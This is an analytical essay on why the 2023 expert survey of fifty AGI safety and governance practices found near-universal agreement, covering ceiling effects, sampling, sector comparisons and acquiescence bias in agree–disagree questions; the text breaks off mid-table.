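# Why surveys of AI safety practices find near-universal agreement, and what questions with trade-offs would show

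## The 2023 survey of fifty safety practices and its near-universal agreement

Developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, can do a lot to reduce the risk that those models cause harm. A developer can hire an outside firm to audit a model before release, test what the model could help a criminal do, screen its customers, or stop a training run when something alarming turns up. Measures like these are called safety practices. Governments and standards bodies want advice on which practices should become normal and which should become law. One way to collect that advice is to give specialists in AI safety, AI governance or a related risk a list of practices and ask whether developers should adopt each one.

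Specialists tend to agree with almost every item on lists of proposed AI safety practices. In the best-known case, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 51 specialists on fifty practices. On average, 85% of those who rated a practice agreed with it. The specialists may hold the same opinion, which would give a regulator broad backing for a long programme. Or the questions may have been of a kind to which hardly anyone says no, in which case the regulator learns little about what to do first, or what to drop when two practices compete for the same staff and money.

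### How a survey turns opinions into numbers

The usual tool is the Likert item, a statement that respondents rate on an ordered scale, usually from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Schuett and colleagues scored the answers -2 for "strongly disagree", -1 for "somewhat disagree", 0 for "neither agree nor disagree", 1 for "somewhat agree" and 2 for "strongly agree". Respondents could also choose "I don't know", which had no score.

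The agreement share is the percentage of respondents who choose "somewhat agree" or "strongly agree", and the mean score is the average of the numbers assigned to the answers. The least supported practice in the survey, that developers should notify other developers before deploying a powerful model, can illustrate both measures. Of the 38 people who responded to it, one strongly disagreed, four somewhat disagreed, eleven neither agreed nor disagreed, twelve somewhat agreed, four strongly agreed, and six did not know.

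- Agreement share: (12 + 4) / 38 = 42.1%
- Mean score: (1 × -2 + 4 × -1 + 11 × 0 + 12 × 1 + 4 × 2) / 32 = 14 / 32 = 0.44

Schuett and colleagues included "I don't know" answers in the denominator of the agreement share but excluded them from the mean, so a practice that many respondents did not understand gets a low agreement share but not necessarily a low mean.

Each summary also loses information. The share gives "somewhat agree" and "strongly agree" equal weight. The mean treats the step from "neither" to "somewhat agree" as equal to the step from "somewhat" to "strongly agree", and methodologists still argue about whether that is legitimate for a single item. For this reason, *From Catering to Clinical Care*, an expert survey about meals on psychiatric wards, used item means only to describe and rank, and showed the full spread of answers beside them. Schuett and colleagues also published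 the full spread, so anyone can redo their calculations.

### Who answered, and what they read

The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, conducted the survey, which concerned "AGI labs". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI systems that reach or exceed human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The term "AGI labs" covered OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which have the stated goal of building AGI, and Microsoft and Meta, which do similar research.

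Schuett and colleagues invited 92 specialists and received 51 responses between 26 April and 8 May 2023. They describe this response rate of 55.4% as high compared with earlier surveys of AI researchers. They selected the specialists by hand, choosing sectors first, then organisations within each sector and people within each organisation, and finally adding some individuals from outside those organisations. Thirty-three respondents agreed to be named, including Stuart Russell of UC Berkeley, Jason Matheny of RAND and Jason Clinton of Anthropic.

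Twenty-five respondents worked at a developer, 13 in academia and 13 in civil society, though they could choose more than one sector. About half of the people judging what developers should do therefore worked for one. Schuett and colleagues concede that they probably invited more people they already knew, and that those who replied may differ from those who did not. The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public evaluations of research, later had the paper evaluated. Reinstein and Pacchiardi (2025) report in *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* that both evaluators rated the paper highly, but also raised sampling bias and the gap between abstract agreement and real-world practice.

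The statements were short and shared a form, typically like "AGI labs should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models." Some had a second sentence with an example or a qualification. Schuett and colleagues drew them from what developers already did or had announced they would do, proposals in the literature, and talks with colleagues. One Unjournal evaluator objected that if some of the statements describe what developers already do, and half the sample works for developers, then some of the agreement comes from staff approving their own companies' practices.

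Thirty of the statements required an answer and twenty were optional. Between 36 and 39 people rated each optional statement, and the 51 respondents gave 2,285 ratings in total, about 45 each. The median respondent finished the questionnaire in eleven minutes, which leaves about fifteen seconds to read and rate each statement. Schuett and colleagues also held a one-hour workshop for the same invitees on 5 May, three days before the survey closed. Twenty-one people came, and the hosts reminded them to fill in the questionnaire, so a few may have answered it just after discussing how to create best practices.

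### The results, top to bottom

Of the 2,285 ratings, 1,961 were in agreement, including 1,284 of "strongly agree", the top of the scale. Respondents disagreed in 103 cases (4.5%), neither agreed nor disagreed in 123, and did not know in 98. The mean across all fifty practices was 1.39, slightly less than halfway between "somewhat agree" and "strongly agree".

A majority agreed with 49 of the 50 practices. Twenty practices had an agreement share above 90%, and seven reached 98%:

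- assessing the risks of a model before deploying it
- evaluating models for dangerous capabilities, such as their potential for misuse or manipulation
- commissioning outside audits of models
- placing safety restrictions on how people can use a model
- external red teaming, in which outsiders attack a model to find its faults
- monitoring deployed systems and their uses
- reviewing research internally for potential harms before publishing it

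Schuett and colleagues also asked what the list had left out, and respondents proposed another fifty practices. *New Survey*, a summary by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues for a wider audience, reported "overwhelming support" for many of the practices.

The table gives the raw counts for nine practices from different parts of the list.

| Practice | Strongly disagree | Somewhat disagree | Neither | Somewhat agree | Strongly agree | Don't know | Agreement share | Mean |
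|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment risk assessment | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 47 | 0 | 98.0% | 1.90 |
| Third-party model audits | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 43 | 0 | 98.0% | 1.80 |
| Red teaming | 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 42 | 0 | 98.0% | 1.76 |
| Internal review before publication | 1 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 38 | 0 | 98.0% | 1.69 |
| Pausing training of dangerous models | 1 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 38 | 0 | 92.2% | 1.61 |
| No unsafe open-sourcing | 1 | 6 | 1 | 14 | 29 | 0 | 84.3% | 1.25 |
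| Enterprise risk management | 2 | 1 | 6 | 15 | 14 | 13 | 56.9% | 1.00 |
| Avoid capabilities jumps | 2 | 4 | 6 | 13 | 8 | 4 | 56.8% | 0.64 |
| Notify other labs | 1 | 4 | 11 | 12 | 4 | 6 | 42.1% | 0.44 |

Even the five lowest mean scores were positive: notifying other labs (0.4), avoiding capabilities jumps (0.6), letting researchers from other developers scrutinise a model before deployment (0.7), notifying the people a model will harm (0.9) and notifying a state actor before deployment (0.9). Avoiding capabilities jumps, which means not deploying models much more capable than any existing ones, drew the most opposition, from six of 37 respondents (16.2%). All five statements except notifying a state actor were optional. About a quarter of the sample skipped the optional statements, and how they would have answered is unknown.

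The statement on enterprise risk management, a company-wide framework for handling risk, had a low share of agreement mostly because 13 of the 51 respondents chose "I don't know". Schuett and colleagues suspect that many had never heard of the frameworks it cited as examples. Among the 38 who gave an opinion, 76% agreed.

Schuett and colleagues report one finding about groups, that developers' staff agreed more (mean 1.54) than people in civil society (1.36) or academia (1.16). The gap is statistically significant, and they suggest that people closer to the technology endorse the practices more. But their table of sector means for each practice does not support this. Averaged over the fifty practices, its figures are about 1.42 for developers' staff and 1.45 for academics. The table covers 11 academics and the headline comparison 13, which might explain some of the difference for academics,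 but both include 25 people from developers.

The significance test is also shaky. Its statistic, U, counts pairs with one observation from each group, so 25 people and 13 people could produce at most 325. The published figure is 325,295. The test must have treated every rating as a separate observation, although one person's 45 ratings are hardly independent of one another. For individual practices, Schuett and colleagues found no significant differences between sectors, though some gaps were wide. For example, staff at AI developers rated pausing the training of dangerous models 1.36 on average, and everyone else rated it 1.91.

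### What happens to data at the ceiling

A survey reaches an agreement ceiling when answers cluster so close to the top of the scale that the results no longer show which items respondents support more strongly. Similarly, if every pupil gets full marks on an exam, they may all be excellent, but the teacher can't tell from the marks who is best.

Questionnaire designers have a rule of thumb that an item has a ceiling effect if more than 15% of respondents choose the highest answer. Virijai, Prima and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling Effects in Satisfaction-Based Survey Items*, applied it to course ratings that 348 trainee science teachers in Indonesia gave on a four-point scale. All 22 items about teaching exceeded the threshold, and on average about half of the respondents chose the top answer. The ratings had practically no correlation with the trainees' motivation. Virijai and colleagues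 point out that clustering at the top of the scale weakens correlations even when a real relationship exists, and they warn against taking uniformly high scores at face value.

By the 15% rule, 49 of the 50 practices in the 2023 survey hit the ceiling, all except notifying other labs. The rule is lenient for a five-point item, since answers spread evenly over the five options would already put 20% at the top. The result is similar under a stricter test, as 33 practices had a median score of 2, the highest possible.

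All fifty-one respondents had to rate the seven practices with 98% agreement, so 98% means 50 people out of 51, and a single respondent moves the share by two percentage points. The remaining response was neutral on risk assessment, "don't know" on dangerous capability evaluations, "somewhat disagree" on outside audits, and "strongly disagree" on red teaming.

If the 51 respondents had been a random sample of a larger group of specialists, support from 50 of them would fit reasonably well with true support anywhere from about 90% to nearly 100% (the 95% confidence interval). They were not a random sample, so the real uncertainty is greater, and no formula gives its size.

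Because the same people rated both practices, a comparison between two practices depends only on the respondents who backed one and not the other. If the practices were equally popular, each of those respondents would be equally likely to have backed either one, as in a coin toss. Five such respondents would all back the same practice one time in 16, which is too often to rule out luck by the usual 5% standard. Six would do so one time in 32. A practice with 50 supporters is therefore distinguishable only from a practice with 44 (86%) or fewer, even if everyone who backed the less popular practice also backed the more popular one.

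Of the thirty compulsory practices, 17 had 45 supporters or more. By share of agreement, pausing the training of dangerous models (47 supporters) and military-grade information security (45) are statistically indistinguishable from red teaming, as are all the practices in between. Counting only "strongly agree" answers separates the practices slightly. Risk assessment had 47 such answers and internal review had 38, a difference that may not be due to chance. But the five practices with the highest means had between 42 and 47, which is too close to rank them reliably.

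Near-universal agreement also makes it hard to compare groups. When only one person in the whole sample withholds agreement on a practice, no test will find a difference between developers' staff and academics, even if the two groups would answer a harder question differently. Schuett and colleagues also ran a cluster analysis to look for groups of respondents with similar answers, but the clusters separated poorly. They suggest the small sample as one possible reason. Another, at least as likely, is that hardly anyone disagreed about most of the items.

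None of this changes the large gap between the most and least supported practices, pre-deployment risk assessment (50 of 51) and notifying other labs (16 of 38). But because only 38 people answered the question about notifying other labs, the confidence interval for its support runs from about 28% to 58%. Its place as the only practice without majority support could therefore be due to chance in who replied.

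### What the authors hoped the result would do

Schuett and colleagues posted their paper on 11 May 2023, three days after the survey closed, while governments were hurrying to draft AI rules. In their simple picture of how such rules come about, companies experiment, best practices emerge, the practices feed into standards, and lawmakers write the standards into law. They meant the survey to help best practices emerge.

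The 2023 survey paper was meant to help developers check their own conduct against the list and fill the gaps, for instance by following through on promised outside audits or by appointing a chief risk officer. It also offered its findings to the drafters of the EU's AI Act and of the UK's planned regulation, and to standards bodies in the United States and Europe. It said American regulators and legislators could use them "to prioritize different policy interventions".

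Checking a developer's conduct against the list is a reasonable use of the survey. For example, if a developer does no pre-deployment risk assessment, the survey shows that 50 of 51 specialists think it should. The survey is less useful for setting priorities, because agreement with the most popular practices is too close to the maximum to rank them. A legislator with room in a bill for five of the fifty practices could safely leave out notifying other labs, but would get very little help in choosing among the seventeen near the top.

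There are four possible explanations for the high agreement, and more than one may be true. The specialists may simply agree, which is how Schuett and colleagues interpret most of the result when they call the high agreement "a feature, not a bug". The question format may have produced some of the agreement, because people tend to agree with a statement whatever it says. The wording may have been loose enough ("appropriate safety restrictions") for people with different measures in mind to approve the same statement. Finally, the statements mentioned no trade-offs, which led one of the evaluators quoted by Reinstein and Pacchiardi to ask whether respondents would still support red teaming or outside audits that delayed a product release for a long time.

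## The case that the agreement is real and useful

Schuett and colleagues suspected that respondents would have agreed less if each statement had specified exactly how to carry out the practice. They kept the wording abstract on purpose, because they wanted to know what specialists thought of the general idea behind each practice. This is why they call the high agreement "a feature, not a bug". It shows which ideas have support, and other people can then work out the details.

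### Settling whether before how

A rule on outside audits must settle who may act as an auditor, how much access to the model the auditor gets, and whether a bad report can stop a release. These questions come after the question of whether developers should commission audits at all. A standards body that knows 50 of 51 specialists want audits can skip that first debate and spend its meetings on access and qualifications. Schuett and colleagues expected later work to follow this order, from general agreement to details, and said that a single survey could not do all of it.

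The specialists also supported practices that developers had not publicly committed to by the spring of 2023. OpenAI had announced plans for outside audits of its models, but Schuett and colleagues found no similar statement from Google DeepMind or Anthropic. They also found no public information on emergency response plans, which 49 of 51 respondents supported, or on whether any developer assessed a model's risks before training it, which 48 supported. After the survey, a developer that refused to do these things could hardly say that specialists were divided about them.

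However, "whether" and "how" are harder to separate than this argument assumes. The statements gave no dates, and Schuett and colleagues concede that some respondents may have read "should" as "now" and others as "as we approach AGI". If two specialists agree that developers should commission audits, but one is thinking of the next model and the other of a model five years away, they have not agreed on whether the next model needs an audit.

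### A portfolio instead of a ranking

Schuett and colleagues also say that developers need a portfolio of practices. If they are right, it matters less that the survey cannot rank the most popular practices, because developers should adopt all of them.

They state this claim briefly, but their list suggests an argument for it. They sort the fifty practices into areas such as development, deployment, external scrutiny and information security, and practices in different areas often depend on each other. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities achieves little without a policy of pausing when the tests find one. Restricting who can use a model achieves little without security good enough to stop a thief copying its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Tests before release will miss some problems, so a developer also has to monitor the model afterwards and have a plan for switching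 it off. Asking which of these practices matters most may therefore not be very useful.

Schuett and colleagues also take the extra practices that respondents suggested as a sign that the original fifty are not enough for good governance.

But a portfolio divides a limited sum among investments, and two investors who hold the same shares in different proportions can have very different results. Developers also have limited staff and time to divide among safety practices. The portfolio claim is strong for practices that cost little, such as publishing a statement about how the company makes high-stakes decisions. It is weaker for security that can withstand an intelligence agency, because that security could take up a large part of a company's budget. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the suggestion by Schuett and colleagues that American legislators could use the findings to set priorities,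 since requiring every practice would set no priorities among them.

Some of the practices may also conflict with each other. Letting researchers from rival companies examine a model before its release makes it harder to protect the model from industrial espionage. Of those who answered, 97% supported protection against espionage and 59% supported scrutiny by rivals. At the workshop that Schuett and colleagues held during the survey, participants warned that cooperation between developers could raise antitrust problems.

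### Signs that respondents were discriminating

The results vary too much across the fifty practices for respondents to have simply ticked "agree" for every one. Mean scores ranged from 0.4 to 1.9. Disagreement ranged from zero for seven practices to 16.2% for avoiding capabilities jumps, and "I don't know" answers reached 25.5% for enterprise risk management.

On average, each of the survey's 51 respondents disagreed with two practices, took no side on two or three, and answered "I don't know" to about two. On enterprise risk management alone, 22 people withheld agreement, so at least that many did so at least once.

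The best evidence comes from similar statements. Three had the form "AGI labs should notify X before deploying", with a different X each time. Two were proposals for third-party audits, one of models and the other of governance structures. Another two were proposals for developers to adopt an established framework adapted to AGI, one for information security and the other for risk management.

| Statement | Respondents | Agree | Disagree | Don't know | Mean |
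|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission outside audits of models | 51 | 98.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 1.80 |
| Commission outside audits of governance structures | 37 | 86.5% | 2.7% | 5.4% | 1.34 |
| Comply with information security standards | 51 | 78.4% | 5.9% | 13.7% | 1.48 |
| Implement enterprise risk management | 51 | 56.9% | 5.9% | 25.5% | 1.00 |
| Notify a state actor before deployment | 51 | 72.5% | 9.8% | 5.9% | 0.90 |
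| Notify affected parties before deployment | 36 | 55.6% | 5.6% | 22.2% | 0.89 |
| Notify other developers before deployment | 38 | 42.1% | 13.2% | 15.8% | 0.44 |

Agreement with the three statements about notification differed by up to 30 percentage points, even though their wording was nearly the same. Some of the gap comes from "I don't know" answers, and some may come from who chose to answer the two optional statements. But among people who gave an opinion, 77% wanted developers to notify a state actor and only 50% wanted them to notify other developers, so respondents must have been thinking about who would receive the notice.

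The "I don't know" answers also suggest that respondents weren't simply agreeing with whatever sounded responsible. Enterprise risk management sounds very responsible, but thirteen specialists said they could not judge it.

This evidence supports the differences between practices better than it supports the overall level of agreement. If the question format raised support for every practice by about the same amount, notifying other developers would still come last and outside audits of models would still be near the top, but the average of 85% would be too high. The evidence therefore rules out inattention as the explanation for the high agreement, but it doesn't show how many respondents would have supported each practice if the questions had made it easier to say no.

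### Did the people who would bear the costs agree most?

Schuett and colleagues reported that developers' staff agreed with the practices more than people in civil society or academia did. Defenders of the survey can point out that staff have to live with the consequences if their company delays a release for an audit or hires a chief risk officer, while academics who recommend these measures do not. High agreement among staff would then be the best available sign that specialists had the drawbacks in mind and supported the practices anyway.

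The first problem with this reading is that the staff in the sample probably would not have borne the burden of the practices themselves. Schuett and colleagues selected respondents for their knowledge of AI safety and governance. Of the 33 respondents who agreed to be named, twelve listed a developer as their affiliation, and eleven of those listed Google DeepMind. They included Rohin Shah and Victoria Krakovna, who had written about the strategy of DeepMind's alignment team, which works on making models behave as intended. A rule that requires more safety work could be very expensive for their employer while giving their own teams more staff and influence. A survey of product managers or finance directors would be a better test.

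The second problem is that the reported gap does not match the published averages for each practice, as the previous section explained. Those averages also show where staff agreed more and where less. The table compares staff with the 22 respondents from academia and civil society. The first two rows are averages of the published means.

| | Developers' staff | Academia and civil society |
|---|---|---|
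| Average of the 30 compulsory statements | 1.42 | 1.53 |
| Average of the 20 optional statements | 1.43 | 1.19 |
| Pausing training of dangerous models | 1.36 | 1.91 |
| Complying with security standards | 1.27 | 1.79 |
| Registering large training runs with a state actor | 0.87 | 1.32 |
| Notifying a state actor before deployment | 0.55 | 1.23 |
| Giving independent researchers access to deployed models | 1.38 | 0.90 |
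| Letting other developers' researchers scrutinise a model | 1.22 | 0.25 |

The comparison between staff and outsiders is fairer for the compulsory statements, because everyone had to respond to them. Staff rated 18 of those 30 statements lower than the outsiders did and 12 higher. Staff gave higher ratings than outsiders mainly on the optional statements, where on average about 20 of the 25 staff gave a scored answer, but only 12 of the 22 outsiders did.

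Staff were also less keen on several practices that would burden their employers most directly or give a government a say in their plans, such as pausing training or registering a training run. They were keener on opening their models to other researchers, which is hard to explain by self-interest alone. Any of these gaps could be due to chance, because the groups were small and the differences on single practices were not significant. Taken together, the results support the modest claim that safety specialists inside the companies agreed with the list about as strongly as specialists outside them, but not the claim that the people who would bear the burden agreed most.

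### The objection about how the statements were selected

An Unjournal evaluator, quoted by Reinstein and Pacchiardi, suspected that high agreement among staff came partly from staff approving their own companies' practices. The sector averages allow a rough test, because staff with this bias should rate practices their companies already follow well above outsiders' ratings. Red teaming was already common at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but the mean ratings were 1.76 for staff and 1.73 for outsiders. OpenAI and Google DeepMind already monitored their deployed systems, but staff rated monitoring slightly lower than outsiders did, 1.72 against 1.82. Bug bounties, which are payments to people who report faults, fit the evaluator's suspicion better. OpenAI had recently started such a programme, and staff rated the practice 1.62 against 1.36 among outsiders. Staff bias therefore explains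 at most a small part of the high agreement.

The selection of statements could still have raised agreement in every sector. Practices that companies have adopted voluntarily, or have announced that they will adopt, are likely to be ones that few people mind. Proposals that would have divided specialists had less chance of getting onto the list. Some of them turned up among the respondents' own suggestions:

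- considering caps on the size of models
- replacing one ever-larger model with a group of models of limited size
- giving an independent board the mandate to put benefits for society above profit
- letting citizens' assemblies help decide how much risk is acceptable

The 51 respondents weren't asked to rate these four practices, and it's hard to believe that all four would have reached 85%. The average agreement covers only the fifty practices on the list, and a different list could have produced a very different average. The evaluator suggested that Schuett and colleagues should have stated a criterion for including or excluding practices.

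There is no sign that the survey left out anything most specialists considered essential. The paper reports that only two of the fifty additional practices came from more than one respondent, and two people suggested each of those. They were an internal review board and a merge-and-assist clause, which is a promise to stop competing with a rival that is close to building AGI safely and to help it instead.

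### What the Unjournal evaluators concluded

The objection about selection comes from the most thorough public review of the 2023 survey, an Unjournal package of two anonymous evaluations. The Unjournal's evaluators rate research that is already public, and it does not accept or reject papers. By June 2025 it had published 37 such packages, mostly on quantitative social science and economics. *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Pacchiardi and Reinstein, 2025) presents the package on the survey and discloses a minor conflict of interest in the second evaluation.

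Both of The Unjournal's evaluators considered the paper valuable for policy. The abstract of *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025) praises the paper for basing the debate on evidence about expert opinion. The evaluator worried that the sample may contain too many safety-minded people.

The evaluators complained more broadly that the paper drew stronger conclusions from the agreement than the data allowed. The second evaluator noted that agreement with a practice "could indicate a host of different things" and wanted this stated alongside the results. As an example, Reinstein and Pacchiardi quote an evaluator who was willing to accept the paper's conclusion that developers need to improve their risk management but could not see how it followed from the results.

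This criticism is largely right. A survey about what developers should do cannot show what they fail to do. Schuett and colleagues separately observed that developers did not seem to have board risk committees, chief risk officers or internal audit teams. They urged developers to consider all three, along with enterprise risk management. Agreement was 86% for the internal audit team, just above the 85% average, but 81% for the board committee, 79% for the chief risk officer and 57% for enterprise risk management. "I don't know" answers account for much of the shortfall, which suggests that many specialists knew little about corporate risk management.

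In August 2025 Reinstein called for a follow-up survey that would take sample selection and question design more seriously.

### What the defence still has to show

The agreement is real only if it holds when the question format changes. Fifty people agreed that developers should commission outside audits before release. Nearly all of them would also have to choose an audit before release from a list that presented an audit after release, or no audit, as equally respectable answers.

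The agreement must also survive more specific wording. Schuett and colleagues expected agreement to fall somewhat in that case, and their argument still holds if most supporters of a practice would support some version that a developer could carry out. If supporters split into camps that each reject the others' version, the survey does not even show whether specialists want the practice.

Finally, the agreement must hold when a question states what respondents would have to give up. One survey result offers some support for this. Forty-nine of the 51 respondents agreed that a significant fraction of a developer's employees should work on safety rather than on making models more capable, and nobody disagreed. Of the fifty statements, this one came closest to asking respondents to give something up. But respondents could decide what counts as a significant fraction, so someone thinking of 5%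 of employees could agree as strongly as someone thinking of 50%.

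## How much of the agreement comes from agree–disagree questions

In the 2023 survey, agreeing with a statement always meant endorsing a safety practice, even when the statement contained a "not". For example, anyone who agreed that developers should not open-source powerful models without showing that it was safe was endorsing a restriction. We therefore cannot use the answers to distinguish respondents who supported a practice from those who would have agreed with most statements from a well-meaning researcher.

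Acquiescence bias is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024), a paper on the use of surveys in AI research and governance, lists it among the risks of surveys. This bias could account for some of the 85% average agreement in the 2023 survey, and experiments on other surveys help estimate how much.

### Why people agree with statements they may not believe

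The educational psychologist Lee Cronbach described acquiescence in the 1940s after studying true–false tests. Students who did not know an answer guessed "true" more often than "false". They got many of the true statements right by guessing, so the false statements were a better test of who knew the material.

The same habit misled researchers who studied politics. Psychologists had measured authoritarianism, roughly a readiness to submit to strong leaders, with a list of statements for which "agree" always counted as the authoritarian answer. People with less education scored higher. In *The American Voter* (1960), Angus Campbell and colleagues showed that this was because people with less education agreed more often with statements of any kind. The 2023 survey has the same weakness, because agreement always counts in one direction.

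More than one hundred studies have since demonstrated the bias, according to *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options* (Saris, Revilla and colleagues, 2010). The paper describes three explanations, which largely match those in Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser's 1981 book on the wording of survey questions. One is that some people agree to be polite and avoid friction. Another is that some people take the statement to be the researcher's view and defer to it because they assume the researcher knows better.

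Jon Krosnick, a Stanford psychologist and co-author of the 2010 paper, developed the third explanation, that agreeing takes less effort. When people consider a statement, they tend to look for reasons it might be true before reasons it might be false, so someone who stops early will have found mostly reasons to agree. A related theory, which *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* summarises, holds that people automatically accept a statement in the course of understanding it and only then decide whether to reject it. Tired or bored respondents may skip that second step.

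### What acquiescence does to an agreement share

To see how much difference this makes, suppose a share *a* of respondents agree with anything and the rest answer sincerely. Let *p* be the share of sincere respondents who support the practice. Suppose also that respondents see both the original statement and a reversed one, where agreeing means opposing the practice.

- Agreement with the original statement: *a* + (1 − *a*)*p*
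- Agreement with the reversed statement: *a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*)

Each sincere respondent agrees with exactly one of the two statements, and each acquiescent respondent agrees with both. The shares who agree with each statement therefore add up to 1 + *a*, so *a* is their sum minus 1.

For example, suppose 85% of specialists agree that developers should commission an outside audit before releasing a model, and 25% agree that developers may release a model without one. Then *a* = 0.85 + 0.25 − 1 = 10%, and sincere support is *p* = (0.85 − 0.10) / 0.90 = 83%.

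Acquiescent respondents may also have opinions, but their answers don't reveal them. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports Krosnick's 1999 estimate that the effect was around 10%. If 10% of respondents are acquiescent and 98% agree with a practice, then 88% sincerely support it, 2% sincerely don't, and the views of the other 10% are unknown. True support is 88% if all of that 10% are against the practice and 98% if all of them are in favour.

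The table applies the model to four results from the 2023 survey. Like the published agreement shares, it counts "neither agree nor disagree" and "I don't know" as not agreeing.

| Result | Agreement share | *p* if *a* = 5% | *p* if *a* = 10% | *p* if *a* = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits of models | 98.0% | 97.9% | 97.8% | 97.4% |
| Average of all fifty practices | 85.2% | 84.4% | 83.6% | 80.3% |
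| Enterprise risk management | 56.9% | 54.6% | 52.1% | 42.5% |
| Notifying other developers | 42.1% | 39.1% | 35.7% | 22.8% |

Acquiescence adds *a*(1 − *p*) to the agreement share, so it adds most where sincere support is lowest. At *a* = 10%, it adds 0.2 percentage points to agreement with outside audits and 6 points to agreement with notifying other developers. If specialists acquiesced to about the same extent on every statement, the popular practices really were popular, and the gap between the most and least popular practices was wider than the survey suggests.

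If sincere respondents were evenly split, the model would produce 85% agreement only if *a*, the share of respondents who agree with everything, were 70%. But everyone had to rate enterprise risk management, and only 57% agreed with it, so *a* can be at most 57%. Even then, average support among sincere respondents would be about two thirds.

This limit applies only to people who agree with everything. A specialist could also agree by default with statements that leave her indifferent and think harder about the others. Then *a* would vary between statements, and those that nobody had thought much about would gain the most agreement. Only an experiment can measure this effect.

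### Experiments that reverse the statement

Seth Hill and Molly Roberts (2023), two political scientists, ran six surveys with thousands of respondents in the United States and China. They asked 53 questions about rumours, conspiracy theories and facts, most taken from other researchers' surveys, and wrote an opposite version of each. The surveys were split-sample experiments, in which researchers randomly give respondents different versions of the same question. For instance, some judged whether "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump" was true, and others judged "Pope Francis DID NOT endorse Donald Trump."

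Without acquiescence, the share of respondents who accept a statement should equal the share who reject its opposite. For 52 of the 53 questions, the original statement produced a higher estimate of belief than its opposite. One claim was that the FBI director had told Congress about new emails on Hillary Clinton's server shortly before the 2016 election. The share who appeared to believe this claim was 64% when the statement asserted it and 22% when the statement denied it. Paying respondents for correct answers did not remove the bias. The gaps were larger in China, possibly because many of the conspiracy theories were American and respondents there had never heard of them.

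A few of the questions, like the statements about AI developers, were about what people should do. Of those who saw the original statement, 80% agreed that "Presidential candidates should accept the outcome of elections even if they narrowly lose." Of those who saw the reversed version, only 52% disagreed that candidates "need not accept" the outcome. In the model, that gap would make *a* 28%. But the two statements aren't exact opposites, because someone who thinks losing candidates should concede but aren't obliged to could sincerely agree with both.

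Reversing the 2023 statements would present the same difficulty. "Developers should not commission outside audits" is not the opposite of "developers should commission outside audits", because a specialist who thinks audits should be optional would reject both. Few people would agree with the reversed statement, so the formula would underestimate *a*. "Developers may release powerful models without an outside audit" is closer to a true opposite.

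Hill and Roberts suggest correcting for the bias by averaging the two estimates. In the audit example, 85% accepted the original and 75% rejected its opposite, so the corrected figure is 80%. This assumes that half of the acquiescent respondents really support audits.

Hill and Roberts had reported that less educated people acquiesced more, which matched decades of earlier research. When Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026) checked these results in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, they found that the data file gave 14 of the 2,055 respondents in one survey an education level of −3105, a code for "none of the above" that the analysis treated as an ordinary number. Without those 14 people, the pattern reversed, and respondents with postgraduate degrees appeared to acquiesce the most. Hill and Roberts corrected the error and called for further study.

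In August 2025 Cruz and colleagues repeated the experiment twice, with 2,193 people from the original survey's online platform and 3,036 people from a panel with better quality control. The gap between the two versions of a question, which corresponds to *a* in the model, averaged 14.7 points in the original data, 11.7 points on the same platform in 2025, and 4.9 points in the better panel. The link between education and acquiescence reappeared on the original platform but not in the better panel.

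Cruz and colleagues conclude that inattentive and dishonest respondents produced the strange link between education and acquiescence. People who click through surveys for money may claim a postgraduate degree they don't have and also agree with whatever they see. On the original platform, a weak link remained even among people who passed every attention check.

The remaining five points are the better guide to how attentive people answer, and they suggest that Krosnick's 10% may be too high for a careful sample. Familiar topics may reduce the bias further. One of the new questions asked about a rumour from the 2024 election campaign that a city official in Springfield, Ohio, had confirmed credible reports of people eating pets. In the better panel, changing "confirmed" to "denied" in the statement did not significantly change how many people believed the rumour.

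### Questions whose answers name the thing measured

Saris and colleagues do not think reversed statements are a good remedy. In their data, the statement that doctors "usually" discuss treatments with patients was more reliable as a question than the statement that they "rarely" do, and other research shows that people make more mistakes when disagreeing with a negative statement. Mixing both kinds of statement also gives people who agree with everything a score in the middle of the scale, although there's no reason to think their opinions are moderate.

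They recommend item-specific questions, whose answer options name what the researcher wants to measure. Instead of asking people whether they agree that their health is excellent, a researcher can ask them to rate it as excellent, very good, good, fair or bad. *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality*, a literature review, points out that agree–disagree scales are easy for researchers to design but take more effort to answer. Respondents have to work out what the statement is about, decide where they stand, and then translate their position into a degree of agreement.

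That translation can go wrong in two ways. First, people with opposite views may both disagree with a statement. Someone in excellent health and someone in poor health could both disagree that their health is "fair". One statement in the 2023 survey was that developers should "strongly consider" releasing powerful models only through an API, an interface that lets customers use a model without holding a copy of it. A specialist could disagree because this asks too much, or because developers should do it rather than just consider it.

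"Strongly agree" is also ambiguous, because some people choose it to express an extreme position and others to express certainty. A specialist who strongly agreed with outside audits might have thought them extremely important, or might have been completely sure that they were somewhat worthwhile. This matters when comparing the practices at the top of the 2023 list, since the number of "strongly agree" answers is one of the few differences between them.

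Saris and colleagues compared the two formats in four experiments within the European Social Survey, a large survey of representative samples in many countries. Each respondent answered the same three questions in two formats about an hour apart, a gap the researchers considered long enough for people to forget their earlier answers. Random subgroups got different formats for the repeated questions.

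If a person's answers to three unrelated questions are more alike when all three use an agree–disagree scale, the scale is influencing the answers. Saris and colleagues used patterns like this to estimate how much of the variation in answers came from real differences of opinion, how much from the format, and how much from random error. They call the share from real differences of opinion the quality of a question, which would be 1 for a perfect question.

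| Topic | Countries | Quality of item-specific questions | Quality of agree–disagree questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| How doctors treat patients | 14 | 0.21 to 0.76 | 0.37 to 0.48 |
| Respondents' own jobs | 10 | 0.80 | 0.58 to 0.64 |
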